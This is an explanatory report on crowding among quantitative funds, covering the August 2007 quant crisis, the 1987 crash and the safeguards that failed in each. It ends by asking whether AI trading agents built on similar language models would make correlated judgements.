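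The same rule was almost unharmed by the crisis of August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund that mostly traded bonds, began to collapse. Khandani and Lo found no sign of stress in the simulated stock fund, although their daily figures include a loss of 1.62 percent on August 31, followed by a gain of 6.59 percent the next day. They suggest three reasons why a crisis in bonds may have spread to quant funds in 2007 but did not in 1998. In 1998, fewer firms ran both kinds of strategy, quant funds had less money, and they had borrowed less.

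### Evidence from individual trades

The first study used closing prices and a rule that considers only a company's latest return. For the second, Khandani and Lo built a portfolio for each of the five factors, buying the top tenth of about 1,500 American stocks on that factor and shorting the bottom tenth. They used records of 805 million trades in these stocks from July to September 2007 to follow the portfolios at five-minute intervals.

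The portfolios of cheap stocks had been losing since the beginning of July, while the two momentum portfolios gained. Khandani and Lo acknowledge that this alone is weak evidence that funds were closing factor portfolios, because investors may simply have turned against cheap companies, many of which were in financial trouble. So they looked at *turnover*, the number of a company's shares traded in a day divided by the number that exist. If funds were closing factor portfolios, turnover should have been unusually high in the stocks at both ends of the rankings, which such funds own or short, and lower in the middle.

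They tested this by fitting an equation to all the stocks each day:

turnover = γ + δ₁|D₁ − 5.5| + δ₂|D₂ − 5.5| + … + δ₅|D₅ − 5.5| + error.

D₁ to D₅ are the stock's ranks on the five factors, from 1 for the bottom tenth to 10 for the top tenth. The term γ is the turnover of a stock in the middle of every ranking, and each δ is how much turnover increases with distance from the middle of that factor's ranking, 5.5.

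Before July 2007, the rankings never explained more than 5 percent of the differences in turnover between stocks. In early August they explained more than 10 percent. On a typical day between July 23 and August 12, a stock at either extreme of price momentum had about two and a half times the turnover of a stock in the middle of every ranking. These figures are the most direct evidence for the unwind hypothesis because they come from real trades rather than a hypothetical fund's profits. But turnover doesn't identify the buyers or sellers, and some of it must have come from investors taking the other side of the trades.

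Khandani and Lo also used the five-minute data to identify two bursts of liquidation before the losses of August 7. The first began on Wednesday, August 1, at about 10:45 a.m. and lasted about 45 minutes. The portfolios built by ranking stocks on book value and earnings fell, and the other three rose slightly. The second lasted from the market's opening on Monday, August 6, until about 1 p.m. and was strongest among financial companies. The seller seems to have held stocks that were cheap compared with book value and had weak recent earnings, and to have shorted stocks with the opposite traits.

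The serious selling may therefore have started on Monday, even though that day looks harmless in the daily figures. But the exact times are less precise than they look, because Khandani and Lo identified the bursts partly by looking at charts of the simulated portfolios.

The portfolios lost money at different times. One built by ranking stocks by book value, with leverage of 8 to 1, would have lost 24 percent between the morning of August 1 and the close on August 7. The momentum portfolios had no large losses until August 8. The price momentum portfolio, with the same leverage, would then have lost about 31 percent in two days.

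In their 2008 draft, Khandani and Lo also tried to name the stocks at the center of Monday's selling. They counted how many of the day's 76 five-minute periods each stock cost a simulated market maker money. Radian, a mortgage insurer, had the highest count, at 35. Khandani and Lo calculated that a stock would average only 7.6 by chance, but this assumes that every stock is equally likely to be among the biggest movers. A stock volatile enough to be among them in every period would average 38 by chance. Radian was volatile that day, trading between $17.44 and $24.50 before closing near its opening price. The list is therefore a better guide to which stocks swung violently than to which ones investors were liquidating.

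### Did the market makers leave?

Turnover does not fully explain why the losses became so much worse on Wednesday, August 8. The pattern of trading that day was much the same as on Monday and Tuesday, except among stocks at the extremes of price momentum. Khandani and Lo suspect that the losses worsened because fewer traders were willing to buy what the funds were selling.

By 2007, hedge funds and banks' trading desks that bought and sold within minutes did much of the market making in American stocks. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, they had no duty to keep trading in bad conditions and could switch off their programs at any time.

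Khandani and Lo simulated one of these traders to see what they faced. Every five minutes, the simulated trader bought the 10% of stocks that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and shorted the 10% that had risen most. The table gives the average result of each round, in hundredths of a percent, for positions held for five minutes and for an hour.

| Day | Held for 5 minutes | Held for 60 minutes |
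|---|---|---|
| Fri., Aug. 3 | +4.3 | −0.6 |
| Mon., Aug. 6 | −1.3 | −5.3 |
| Tue., Aug. 7 | −1.1 | −15.4 |
| Wed., Aug. 8 | −18.7 | −62.5 |
| Thu., Aug. 9 | −9.8 | −26.1 |
| Fri., Aug. 10 | −4.4 | −43.0 |
| Mon., Aug. 13 | −4.9 | −28.7 |
| Tue., Aug. 14 | +5.4 | +10.3 |

The simulated trader, which bet against every five-minute price move, made money steadily in July and again from August 14. In between, it lost money because prices kept moving in the same direction for too long. It lost even on Friday, August 10, when the contrarian rule made a very large profit on daily prices, because the recovery was a trend that lasted for hours.

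Khandani and Lo conclude that the fast traders probably realized from small losses on Monday and Tuesday that far more selling was coming than they could absorb. Some of them withdrew on Wednesday, and the remaining sales pushed prices much further. Others may have left because their firms had lost money on mortgages and wanted to reduce risk everywhere.

A trader who bought Wednesday's losing stocks and shorted its winners at the close would have been down 4 percent a day later but up 8.2 percent after five trading days, without extra borrowing. The size of that gain suggests that few traders were able or willing to make the trade.

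The evidence for a withdrawal is still weak. A market maker loses money in a trend whether or not its competitors have withdrawn, so heavy selling could explain the simulated losses just as well. Khandani and Lo also measured how far prices moved for a trade of a given size. By July 26 this had risen by about half since the start of the month, which does suggest a less liquid market. But the next sudden jump came on Friday, August 10, when prices recovered, two days after the supposed withdrawal. The 2011 version of the paper is more tentative in places about what the market makers did, although its final abstract still dates a sudden withdrawal of their capital to August 8.

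### Who sold first?

Nobody has publicly established who started the selling, or even that there was a single first seller. Prices, trading volumes and the losses that funds reported are on record. The daily and five-minute profits in the tables are what hypothetical funds would have earned at real prices. Khandani and Lo infer the liquidation from these patterns, without having seen the books of any hedge fund or the records of any broker that lent to one.

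Khandani and Lo consider two ways the August 2007 losses could have begun. In the first, a firm that held both mortgages and stocks lost money on the mortgages, perhaps faced a margin call, and sold its stocks because they were the easiest assets to turn into cash. In the second, several quant managers saw trouble in the mortgage market and each decided, without pressure from a lender, to borrow a little less. They did not know how many others held the same positions, and their modest sales moved prices far more than they expected. Khandani and Lo lean toward the first explanation but say that outsiders cannot tell which is correct.

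Both would have affected prices in much the same way, but they suggest different dangers. The first requires a firm in distress. In the second, every manager makes a cautious decision, and none is in trouble until the others act on the same idea.

In 2007, Khandani and Lo thought some people in the industry knew what had happened and only outsiders were guessing. A year later they had changed their minds. Traders that week knew what their own funds had done, but they may not have understood what was happening in the wider market.

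## Why did separate funds hold the same positions, and could they have known?

Quant funds keep their formulas secret, yet the unwind hypothesis holds only if competing funds owned and shorted many of the same stocks. Pedersen (2009) argues in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* that funds didn't need to copy one another to do this. In textbook portfolio theory, investors who have the same data and want the highest return for the risk they take all hold the same portfolio. Real funds estimate risk and return in different ways, so their portfolios overlap only partly. Pedersen, a finance professor affiliated with the quant manager AQR, writes that in many markets, when one manager owned a stock, another manager more often owned it than shorted it.

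### Where the overlap came from

Published research is one likely source of the shared positions. The five factors in Khandani and Lo's second study were well known, and in early August 2007 they explained an unusually large part of the differences in turnover between stocks. If each fund had traded on its own secret discovery, these factors should have explained much less.

Funds may also have found the same patterns before academics published them. *Comomentum* (Lou and Polk, 2022) uses stock returns to estimate how many investors are trading on momentum. It finds that heavy momentum trading led to poor returns for the strategy even between 1981 and 1994, mostly before Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman published the best-known academic paper on momentum in 1993.

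The evidence on shared data and software is mostly testimony. *Manager Crowding and Portfolio Construction* (Lee, Ruban and colleagues, 2012) quotes an investment professional who found crowding unsurprising because "we all use similar software and data". According to *Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing*, almost every major data vendor sells tools for testing strategies on past prices. These tools make it easy for many firms to run the same tests, but that doesn't prove the firms bought the same stocks.

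Many funds also use a commercial *risk model*, which estimates how much each stock tends to move and which stocks move together. If two funds like different stocks but their shared model rates airlines as very risky, both will hold fewer airlines. Both will also miss any risk that the model leaves out. Pedersen simulated a portfolio based on value and momentum, with expected volatility set at 6 percent a year using a well-known commercial model. That implies a typical four-day move of about 0.74 percent, but the portfolio lost about 25 percent in four days of August 2007. The model left out the risk that other investors with the same positions would sell, so it would have made every fund that used it feel safer than it was.

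Employees who change firms can take ideas with them. Cliff Asness, for example, ran a quant group at Goldman Sachs before he co-founded AQR. But the evidence that such moves led funds to hold the same positions is anecdotal, and Asness's career alone doesn't show that the two firms later held the same stocks.

Competition probably matters more. Suppose a hundred analysts who have never met test the same 20 trading rules on the same 30 years of prices. If only five made money, all hundred will keep the same five. Investors then put more money into whatever has worked recently. Lou and Polk find that more investors tended to trade on momentum the year after it did well. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on software or staff because it covers several decades, but it concerns only one strategy.

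### Buying without an estimate of value

The Harvard economist Jeremy Stein argued in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (2009) that prices may not become more accurate as professionals do more of the trading, because a professional often can't tell how many others are making the same trade.

This matters less to an investor who has an estimate of what a stock is worth. Someone who thinks a $100 share is worth $110 will stop buying once the price reaches $110. They don't need to know how many other people bought it.

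A momentum trader buys because the price has risen, and has no such estimate. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $110, but many investors react slowly, so the price rises only to $104 at first. Each momentum fund then buys enough to raise the price by 20 cents. Thirty funds would bring it to $110. The funds know that there are usually about thirty of them, but this time there are fifty, and the price goes to $114. None of them misread the news, and they were right about the usual number. They also can't detect the mistake from the price, because a rise to $114 might mean that the news was better than they thought.

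Potential buyers had a similar problem in 1987, when they could not tell how many investors planned to sell by formula.

This argument doesn't fit August 2007 very well, because the losses began among stocks that were cheap relative to book value. Book value gave investors a rough guide to what those stocks were worth, but they couldn't see how much the other owners had borrowed or when lenders might want the money back. Stein's second argument, about leverage, fits better. When a fund decides how much to borrow, it considers its own possible losses but not the losses its forced sales would cause at other funds. Funds therefore borrow more than they would if they could all agree on a limit.

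### Leaving together

Pedersen illustrates a rush to sell with a simplified version of a model he built with the economist Markus Brunnermeier. Two funds each own 8 shares of a stock that trades at $116. Every share they sell lowers the price by $1, and every share they buy raises it by $1. One fund loses money on mortgages and has to sell all 8 of its shares.

If the other fund does nothing, the price falls to $108 and the fund in trouble receives $112 a share on average. But if the other fund knows about the forced sale, it can profit by selling its own 8 shares at the same time. The price then falls to $100, and both funds receive an average of $108. Once the forced sale is over, the other fund buys back its 8 shares at an average of $104, which brings the price up to $108. It makes $4 a share, or $32 in total, and the fund in trouble receives $32 less than if it had sold alone.

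So a fund that knows about a competitor's forced sale can make the fall worse, whereas in the models of 1987, prices fell less if investors knew about the insurers' plans. The effect depends on how much spare money the informed investors have. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, if the healthy funds can afford everything the troubled fund has to sell, they compete to buy it and the price doesn't overshoot. If they can't, the price has to fall, and each of them gains by selling early and buying back later. Outsiders with cash could also buy, but Pedersen notes that they need time to build the expertise and systems for these trades.

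A fund may also sell while prices are still high because it expects other funds to sell and worries that falling prices will soon force it to sell too. If enough funds do this, their selling can cause the fall they feared.

### Measuring a crowd

Funds can't see each other's positions, but researchers can look for signs of crowding in prices and trades.

Lou and Polk start with the stocks that a momentum investor would buy or short. Each month, these are the top tenth of stocks by price momentum (the winners) and the bottom tenth (the losers). From each stock's weekly returns, they remove the part that its industry, the overall market, company size and cheapness can explain. If the winners' leftover returns still rise and fall in the same weeks, the same investors may be trading them all together. The measure is

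comomentum = ½ × (C for winners + C for losers),

where C is the average correlation between one stock's leftover return and the return of the rest of its group. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that they move in perfect step. From 1965 to 2011, comomentum averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241.

The table compares a momentum strategy's results after the lowest and highest fifths of readings, adjusted for the market's recent returns and volatility.

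| | After low comomentum | After high comomentum |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return over the next two years | +0.56% | −0.51% |
| Days with a loss of more than 1%, next three months | 8.4% | 22.5% |
| Weeks with a loss of more than 5%, next year | 1.5% | 9.3% |

Lou and Polk also checked the years from 1927 to 1964, when institutions owned few stocks. Comomentum did not predict returns in that period, which is expected if it reflects professional trading. A similar measure for value strategies supports Stein's distinction. After high readings, value strategies earned about 1.2 percentage points a month more than after low ones, whereas momentum earned about 1.1 points less. Crowding seems to do more harm when investors have no estimate of value to limit their trading.

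Volpati and colleagues looked at orders instead. They first worked out what a momentum fund would buy and sell each day if it moved gradually toward its ideal portfolio to save on trading costs. They then compared these implied trades with the actual imbalance in each stock:

imbalance = (buys − sells) ÷ (buys + sells).

Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so a trade counted as a buy if its price was above the midpoint between the highest price bid and the lowest price asked. With 600 buys and 400 sells, the imbalance is 200 out of 1,000, or 0.2.

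The correlation was only about 1 percent, but it was too consistent to be chance, and it grew from 2012 to 2018. Oddly, it was negative, meaning that the market recorded more sells on days when momentum funds should have been buying. Volpati and colleagues think this is because these funds usually post an order and wait for someone to accept it, so a fund's purchase is recorded as a sell. In a separate database that records whether an institution was buying or selling, however it placed the order, the correlation was positive, which supports this explanation.

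They also estimated that trading alongside so many others had cost a simple momentum strategy nearly all its profit. They add that some less crowded versions still made money. They are all affiliated with Capital Fund Management, which runs quant funds, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

The most direct measure needs records that name the traders. Van Kralingen, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2020), in *Crowded trades, market clustering, and price instability*, used the trades of about 50 Dutch banks and investment firms. For every pair of firms that traded a given stock in a month, they counted the other stocks that both firms traded. They then compared the total with what they would expect by chance:

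clustering = actual overlap ÷ expected overlap − 1.

If the actual overlap is 150 and chance would produce 100, clustering is 0.5. Stocks with more clustering had more extreme price moves, but the link was clearer for large gains than for large losses. Clustering made large losses worse only during financial turmoil. A financial supervisor can calculate this measure, but an investor can't, because it requires data on everyone else's trades.

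### Would these measures have given a warning?

Comomentum can show that a loss has become more likely, but not when it will come. It uses a year of weekly returns, so it could not have singled out the week of August 6, 2007. The months with the highest fifth of readings add up to more than nine years, and most days in them passed without a large loss. Polk has said that comomentum rose sharply before momentum stocks fell in March 2014, but one success is weak evidence without a count of the times it rose and no crash followed. Van Kralingen and colleagues cite a study by Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke that found no relation between crowding among institutions and momentum crashes.

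Volpati and colleagues' method would probably not have given a warning in 2007 either. In their institutional database, which runs from 1999 to 2014, the match between the trades a momentum strategy implies and actual orders was noisy but fairly stable. The database covers about a tenth of trading and includes many pension funds and asset managers, so it may have missed the hedge funds that mattered most. Their data on the whole market begin only in 2011.

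A fund manager in early 2007 could therefore have known that quant strategies were popular, because profits had been shrinking for years and money was pouring in. But the manager could not have known how much other funds held in the same stocks or how much they had borrowed, and these measures would not have shown either amount.

### News or crowding?

Funds with similar portfolios can also lose money together because the same news hurts all of them. In July 2007, lenders became less willing to finance buyouts. Buyout firms look for cheap companies with strong cash flow, and so do many quant funds. When buyouts became less likely, these stocks fell. Cheap companies also tended to have more debt, which made them more sensitive to trouble in the credit markets. Every fund that owned them would have lost money even if no other quant fund had sold.

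Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas (2008) give this view some support in *Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management*. They surveyed quant managers and described a crisis that had begun in mid-2007 and was still going on, with many managers doing badly at once. A few days of hurried sales in August can't easily explain months of poor results.

News explains the week of August 6 less well. On Tuesday, Pedersen's simulated portfolio fell in 90 percent of the day's ten-minute intervals. On Friday, it rose in 75 percent of them. Prices usually react to news quickly, so a steady, day-long slide looks more like investors working through large orders. Value and momentum strategies also lost money together, although one usually gains when the other loses. That makes sense if the same funds owned both and were selling them.

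The biggest gap in the evidence is how much the funds sold in 2007. Pedersen cites estimates that quant funds held $300 billion to $400 billion of stock positions in the middle of that year. Some *prime brokers*, the banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, estimated that funds then cut their positions by about half. These are rough figures from unnamed sources. Kyle and Obizhaeva could compare recorded sales with the fall in prices for 1987, but nobody can do the same for 2007 without better data.

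Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?* argues that some overlap between funds is inevitable and can be healthy if managers handle the risk well. Acadian manages quant funds, so it has a reason to reassure investors, but it is right that overlap doesn't have to end in a crash. Quant funds had held similar stocks for years before August 2007 without losses as large as that month's.

### Quant losses after 2007

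Value strategies did badly in 2019 and 2020, and many people blamed crowding. Bouchaud thinks investors were instead leaving these strategies, though he admits there is "no smoking gun". If too many investors had been buying cheap stocks, the gap in price-to-book ratio between cheap and expensive stocks should have narrowed, but he points out that it had widened since 2016.

The pandemic caused a much faster fall in 2020, when American stocks lost about 35 percent of their value between February 19 and March 23. Many quant funds that were supposed to be unaffected by the market also lost heavily. *Quant Bust 2020* (Kakushadze, 2020) blames ordinary investors' selling more than crowding among quant funds. Many of these funds make contrarian bets that gaps between the returns of similar companies within each industry will close. In the panic, investors sold index funds and futures in bulk,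 which disrupted the usual relations between similar stocks and widened those gaps.

Kakushadze compares the $76 billion in market-neutral stock funds with the fall of about $12 trillion in the value of American stocks in 2020 to show how small the quant funds were. This exaggerates the difference, because prices can fall that far without $12 trillion of sales, as 1987 showed. Quant funds that had borrowed may also have had to sell, which would have added to the losses. Selling by ordinary investors is still a plausible main cause of the 2020 losses, but it is a much weaker explanation for August 2007, when the S&P 500 rose on the first two days of heavy quant losses.

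Kakushadze also says that the 2020 losses came even though most hedge funds used machine learning by then. Some of their programs combined millions of weak trading signals into one strong signal that nobody could interpret. Managers using such a program might believe they had found something new while betting on the same few factors as everyone else.

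## Which safeguards failed in each episode, and did they fail for the same reason?

Investors could not see how crowded a strategy was, so they relied on safeguards that take effect once prices begin to fall. A fund's own limits are supposed to contain its losses, and other investors are supposed to buy when somebody sells too cheaply. Most of these safeguards failed in October 1987 and August 2007.

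### Too few buyers in 1987

Portfolio insurance was itself a safeguard, but it protected a fund by selling, so it needed someone else to buy. On the New York Stock Exchange, that was first the job of the *specialists*, dealers who had the sole right to make a market in certain stocks and a duty to keep trading orderly. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms estimated that the specialists began Monday, October 19, with at most $3 billion of buying power, while portfolio insurers had a backlog of more than $8 billion to sell.

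Specialists bought just under $486 million of stock that day, about 2 percent of the exchange's volume. They were limited by their willingness to buy as well as by their capital. In a sample of 50 large stocks, 30 percent of specialists sold more than they bought on Monday, and 82 percent did so on Tuesday. The task force found it understandable that dealers would not spend their capital on a hopeless attempt to stop the selling. Dealers in the over-the-counter market, who had no duty to keep trading orderly, could leave the market more easily, and some stopped answering their phones.

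Value investors, who buy stocks that look cheap, need time to gather information and decide what a company is worth, and they had very little on Monday. But according to the task force's tables, pension funds without portfolio insurance and a group of other financial institutions together bought about $1.5 billion more stock and futures than they sold. Portfolio insurers sold almost $6 billion.

### Broken links between markets

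Index arbitrage should have kept stock and futures prices together, so that sellers in one market could reach buyers in the other. It faltered on Monday afternoon when the exchange's order system fell behind, and almost stopped on Tuesday when the exchange restricted it. CFTC staff found that arbitrageurs' reported stock sales dropped from 37.5 million shares on Monday to 2.2 million on Tuesday. Some form of the restriction lasted until November 9.

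Investors' own rules also kept buyers and sellers apart. Many institutions that owned stocks had no authority to buy futures, however cheap they became, and many portfolio insurers could sell only futures. Even so, a working link between the stock and futures markets would not have stopped the crash. Index arbitrage moves selling from one market to another without absorbing it, and the task force doubted that arbitrage could have handled the roughly $25 billion of sales that the insurers' formulas required.

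Payments were also delayed. On Monday, the futures and options clearinghouses collected $3 billion from member firms to cover losses, but did not pay out the matching gains until the next day. A firm that had lost $50 million on options and made $50 million on futures still had to find $50 million in cash. Banks became nervous and withdrew some credit lines, and some dealers bought less stock because they feared losing their loans.

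### When many funds have the same loss limit

The quant funds of 2007 had risk limits instead of portfolio insurance. A common measure for such limits is *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred.

Suppose a fund owns $100 million of stock with a daily volatility of 1 percent, and limits its value-at-risk to $2.5 million. If returns follow a bell curve, the fund should lose more than $2.33 million on only one day in a hundred. That figure is its value-at-risk, and it is within the limit. If volatility then doubles, value-at-risk rises to $4.66 million, and the fund has to sell almost half its stock, leaving about $54 million, even if it has not lost any money.

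A value-at-risk limit protects a single fund, whose sales barely move the market. If fifty similar funds have the same limit, their sales make prices swing more, which raises measured volatility and requires all fifty to sell again. The calculation treats volatility as external to the fund, although the funds are causing part of it. Khandani and Lo write that value-at-risk breaks down when a strategy is so popular that closing it changes its risk. They call the risk cuts of August 2007 "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

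In a 2004 paper on risk regulation, Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand simulated a market in which traders had to obey uniform value-at-risk limits and compared it with one without limits. With the limits, prices fell further after a shock and took longer to recover, because traders who might have bought at the low prices had reached their own limits. A simulation like this can show how uniform limits do harm, but it can't measure how much harm they did in 2007.

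### The loop between falling prices and tighter credit

Lenders set margin rules to stop a fund from borrowing more than it can repay. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen explained in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009) how these rules can make a fall in prices worse.

A fund with $10 million of capital and a lender that requires a 10 percent margin can hold $100 million of stock. If prices fall 2 percent, the fund loses $2 million. Its remaining $8 million of capital supports only $80 million of stock, but it holds $98 million, so it has to sell $18 million.

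The lender now sees larger price swings. It can't tell whether they come from bad news or from a hurried seller, so it raises the margin to 12.5 percent. The fund's $8 million then supports only $64 million of stock, so the fund must sell another $16 million. A 2 percent fall in prices has led the fund to sell more than a third of its portfolio, before counting any losses from its own sales or those of other funds.

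Brunnermeier thought this kind of amplification explained why the mortgage crisis did so much damage. Khandani and Lo cite his observation that the expected mortgage losses were about as large as the wealth lost in a 2 or 3 percent drop in the American stock market, which is not unusual.

The loop can run even if lenders never raise their margins, according to *A Leverage-Based Measure of Financial Instability* (Adrian, Borowiecki and Tepper, 2014). For example, borrowers might own $10 million of stock, using $1 million of their own capital, with the margin fixed at 10 percent. If prices fall 1 percent, they lose $100,000. Their remaining $900,000 of capital supports $9 million of stock, but they hold $9.9 million, so they sell $900,000.

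The other investors own $90 million of stock and prefer to keep that dollar amount, so after a 1 percent fall they buy $900,000. Sales and purchases just balance. If the borrowers had slightly more than $1 million of capital, their sales would exceed the purchases, and the price would keep falling. In general, the market becomes unstable when

borrowers' capital ÷ margin² > value of the market.

With a margin of 10 percent, the feedback multiplier k reaches 1 when borrowers' capital is only 1 percent of the market's value, compared with 25 percent when the margin is 50 percent. The market becomes unstable sooner if other investors are less eager to buy, as they were in 1987.

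In the model, borrowers always borrow as much as they can, which exaggerates the danger. The danger also depends on how large the investors are relative to the market. Adrian and colleagues estimate that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and similar investors were too small to destabilize the stock market in 1998, but possibly large enough to destabilize some smaller markets. The quant funds of 2007 may have been in a similar position, since they were small relative to the whole stock market but large among investors betting on the differences between stocks.

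Nobody outside the industry knows how much of the selling in August 2007 was forced by lenders. Khandani and Lo think that some funds cut their positions voluntarily and others had exceeded their *prime brokers'* limits. They also explain that these lenders had not limited borrowing earlier because neither funds nor brokers want to cut back alone. A fund that borrows less than its rivals reports lower returns, and a broker that lends less loses business.

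### Rivals that owned the same stocks

When one quant fund sells in a hurry, the natural buyer is another quant fund. Its formulas cover the same stocks, so it is best able to recognize the bargains, and under a contrarian rule it would buy them. But in August 2007 many of these funds were among the investors least able to buy, because they already owned the falling stocks, had borrowed to buy them, and were losing money on them.

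The table sorts the main safeguards by what seems to have gone wrong.

| Safeguard | What happened | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Its formulas required more sales than buyers could absorb | Lack of capacity |
| Specialists, 1987 | They had at most $3 billion, and many stopped buying | Lack of capacity |
| Value investors, 1987 | They had too little time to judge prices | Lack of capacity |
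| Index arbitrage, 1987 | Orders ran late, then the exchange restricted it | Broken link |
| Market makers, 2007 | Some probably withdrew | Lack of capacity |
| Risk limits, 2007 | Similar funds reached them together | Same positions |
| Lenders' margin rules, 2007 | Losses on similar portfolios reduced what many funds could borrow | Same positions |
| Rival quant funds, 2007 | They owned what others were selling | Same positions |

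Some of these choices are debatable. For example, portfolio insurance was a shared rule, so it could be grouped with the shared positions of 2007. But in 1987 some investors without it wanted to buy and had too little money and time to do so.

Khandani and Lo see August 2007, like October 1987 and the fall of internet stocks in 2000, as a case of investors taking risks and then rushing to safety. That describes the sellers in 1987 and 2007, but buyers were missing for different reasons. In 1987 the limit was capacity. Specialists could have bought more if they had had $30 billion, and a faster order system would have kept index arbitrage going for longer. In 2007 the problem was shared positions, since ten more quant funds with the same positions would have meant ten more potential sellers.

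Only this last problem resembles the risk of sharing an AI model, because a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. But the rival funds had probably not misjudged the stocks, since prices rebounded on Friday. They failed to buy because they were short of money, whereas copies of a shared model could all misjudge the stocks.

The funds' risk estimates fit that kind of error more closely. Matthew Rothman, then an analyst at Lehman Brothers, wrote that the risk models had understated the danger because they did not allow for quant managers "becoming our own asset class" (quoted in Khandani and Lo). Checking one of these models against another with the same gap would not have revealed the problem.

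### What helped

In 1987, some of the insurance programs' own clients reduced the selling. The CFTC staff interviewed managers of several large pension funds about what they did when their models told them to sell:

- One fund ended its insurance program on Monday, after its outside manager had sold all the futures that exchange limits allowed. It still had the manager continue selling over the following days, until half its portfolio was hedged.
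- Another stopped selling around noon on Monday because futures had become so cheap. It started again on later days whenever the gap between futures and stock prices narrowed.
- A third refused to sell futures at Monday's prices, though it sold some stock. It raised its protection from 50 to 65 percent of its portfolio by the end of the month.
- A small fund did most of its selling on Monday, then bought futures on Tuesday and cut its protection from about 85 percent to 40 percent.

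Most of these funds still wanted protection. They spread their sales over days or weeks, which gave buyers time to arrive. At least two were able to wait partly because they had already followed the rule and sold heavily before Monday.

Companies' share buybacks brought in new money. By Tuesday evening they had announced more than $6 billion of purchases, according to the task force, slightly more than insurers had sold on Monday. The announcements probably helped before the companies had spent much of the money. Investors feared that prices were falling because of bad news they had not heard, and a company that announced a buyback was signaling that its managers knew of none.

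On Tuesday morning, the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash, which encouraged banks to keep lending to securities firms. The task force believed that far worse might have happened without this promise. But futures fell 27 percent later that morning, so the promise did more to prevent defaults than to hold up prices.

The best-known rescue of August 2007 came on the 13th, when Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and outside investors, including the billionaire Eli Broad, were putting $3 billion into its Global Equity Opportunities fund, which had about $3.6 billion left. Goldman managed the fund but had not invested in it before, according to Euromoney's *Monday August 13*. The bank blamed the losses partly on "overlapping trades" and argued that the fund's holdings were worth more than their market prices.

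New capital lets a fund reduce its leverage without selling. With $6.6 billion instead of $3.6 billion, the fund could have kept every position and still cut its leverage by 45 percent. Goldman Sachs said it had also reduced the fund's risk, so it had probably sold some positions anyway.

This money probably did not turn the market. Prices had already rebounded on Friday, before the announcement, and Khandani and Lo's simulated fund, leveraged 8 to 1, lost another 3 percent on Monday. The investment may have prevented further forced sales, but we can't check without the trading records of the fund that received it.

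Ignoring a formula is not a safeguard in itself. The pension funds, companies and investors who helped steady prices all departed from what the crowd was doing, but the traders who sold ahead of portfolio insurers in 1987 followed no formula, and they made the fall worse. In August 2007, the contrarian rule called for larger purchases after larger falls, so managers who used such a rule but cut their positions overrode a model that would have steadied prices.

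Access to money mattered as much as independent judgement. Companies could pay for buybacks without a margin loan, and the Federal Reserve could not run out of dollars. A quant manager who correctly predicted on Thursday night that prices would recover still needed a lender willing to wait, even if the fund had just lost a quarter of its capital, as Khandani and Lo's simulated fund had.

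## Do AI investors built on similar models trade alike?

The quant funds of 2007 independently built similar portfolios using the same data and published research. Investors who rely on *large language models*, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could end up with similar portfolios with less effort, because the model does much of the analysis for them. How similar their portfolios become depends on how similar the models' judgements are and how the models behave when they trade with one another.

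### Who uses the models, and who makes them

Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). An *agent* here is a program whose model decides what to trade and can place orders itself. Many more people ask a chatbot for advice and do the trading themselves. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group report finding that 56 percent of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Of those users, 37 percent used it for investment research and recommendations.

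Professional investors have a reason to adopt AI too. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that hedge funds using generative AI earn 2 to 4 percent more a year than other funds, after adjusting for risk. The difference may arise because better-run funds adopted AI sooner, but rivals who see those returns will probably adopt it anyway.

A handful of companies make the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Wang and Saxena add that builders of trading agents tend to copy a few published designs, which share models and news feeds. But we can't infer from the number of leading developers how investors divide among them. Goldstein (2026) points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that researchers have no data on which market players rely on which algorithms.

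### How many independent opinions?

Averaging many people's estimates usually improves accuracy, because some guess too high and others too low. Averaging helps less if people make the same mistakes.

Suppose N investors each estimate what a share is worth. Each investor's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two investors' errors is ρ. To find the variance of the average error, add up the N variances of σ² and the N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by N². The result is

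σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N].

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to nothing, but ρ stays. For independent investors the variance would be σ² ÷ N, so N correlated investors are as accurate on average as this many independent ones:

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 investors count as | 100 investors count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
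| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When investors' errors have a correlation of 0.48, the average of even a million estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. If each investor is typically wrong by $10, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically wrong by $1, but the average of 100 estimates with this correlation is typically wrong by about $7.

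If everyone in a market of 100 investors relied on similar models, they would still trade with the money of 100 investors, but prices could reflect only about two opinions.

### Do different models make the same misjudgements?

The figure of 0.48 comes from an experiment by Ross and colleagues. They gave seven language models 64 invented trading situations, which differed in how far the price was from the stock's true value, how it had moved recently, how volatile it was and what analysts thought. They put each situation to each model five times and averaged the answers. For each model, they then fitted the equation

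trade = a + λ × (true value − price) + residual.

The number λ measures how strongly the model trades toward the true value, a is a constant, and the residual is the part of the trade that the gap in price doesn't explain. Ross and colleagues compared the residuals of all 21 pairs of models. They calculated that averaging over an unlimited number of such models would leave a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation of 0.48.

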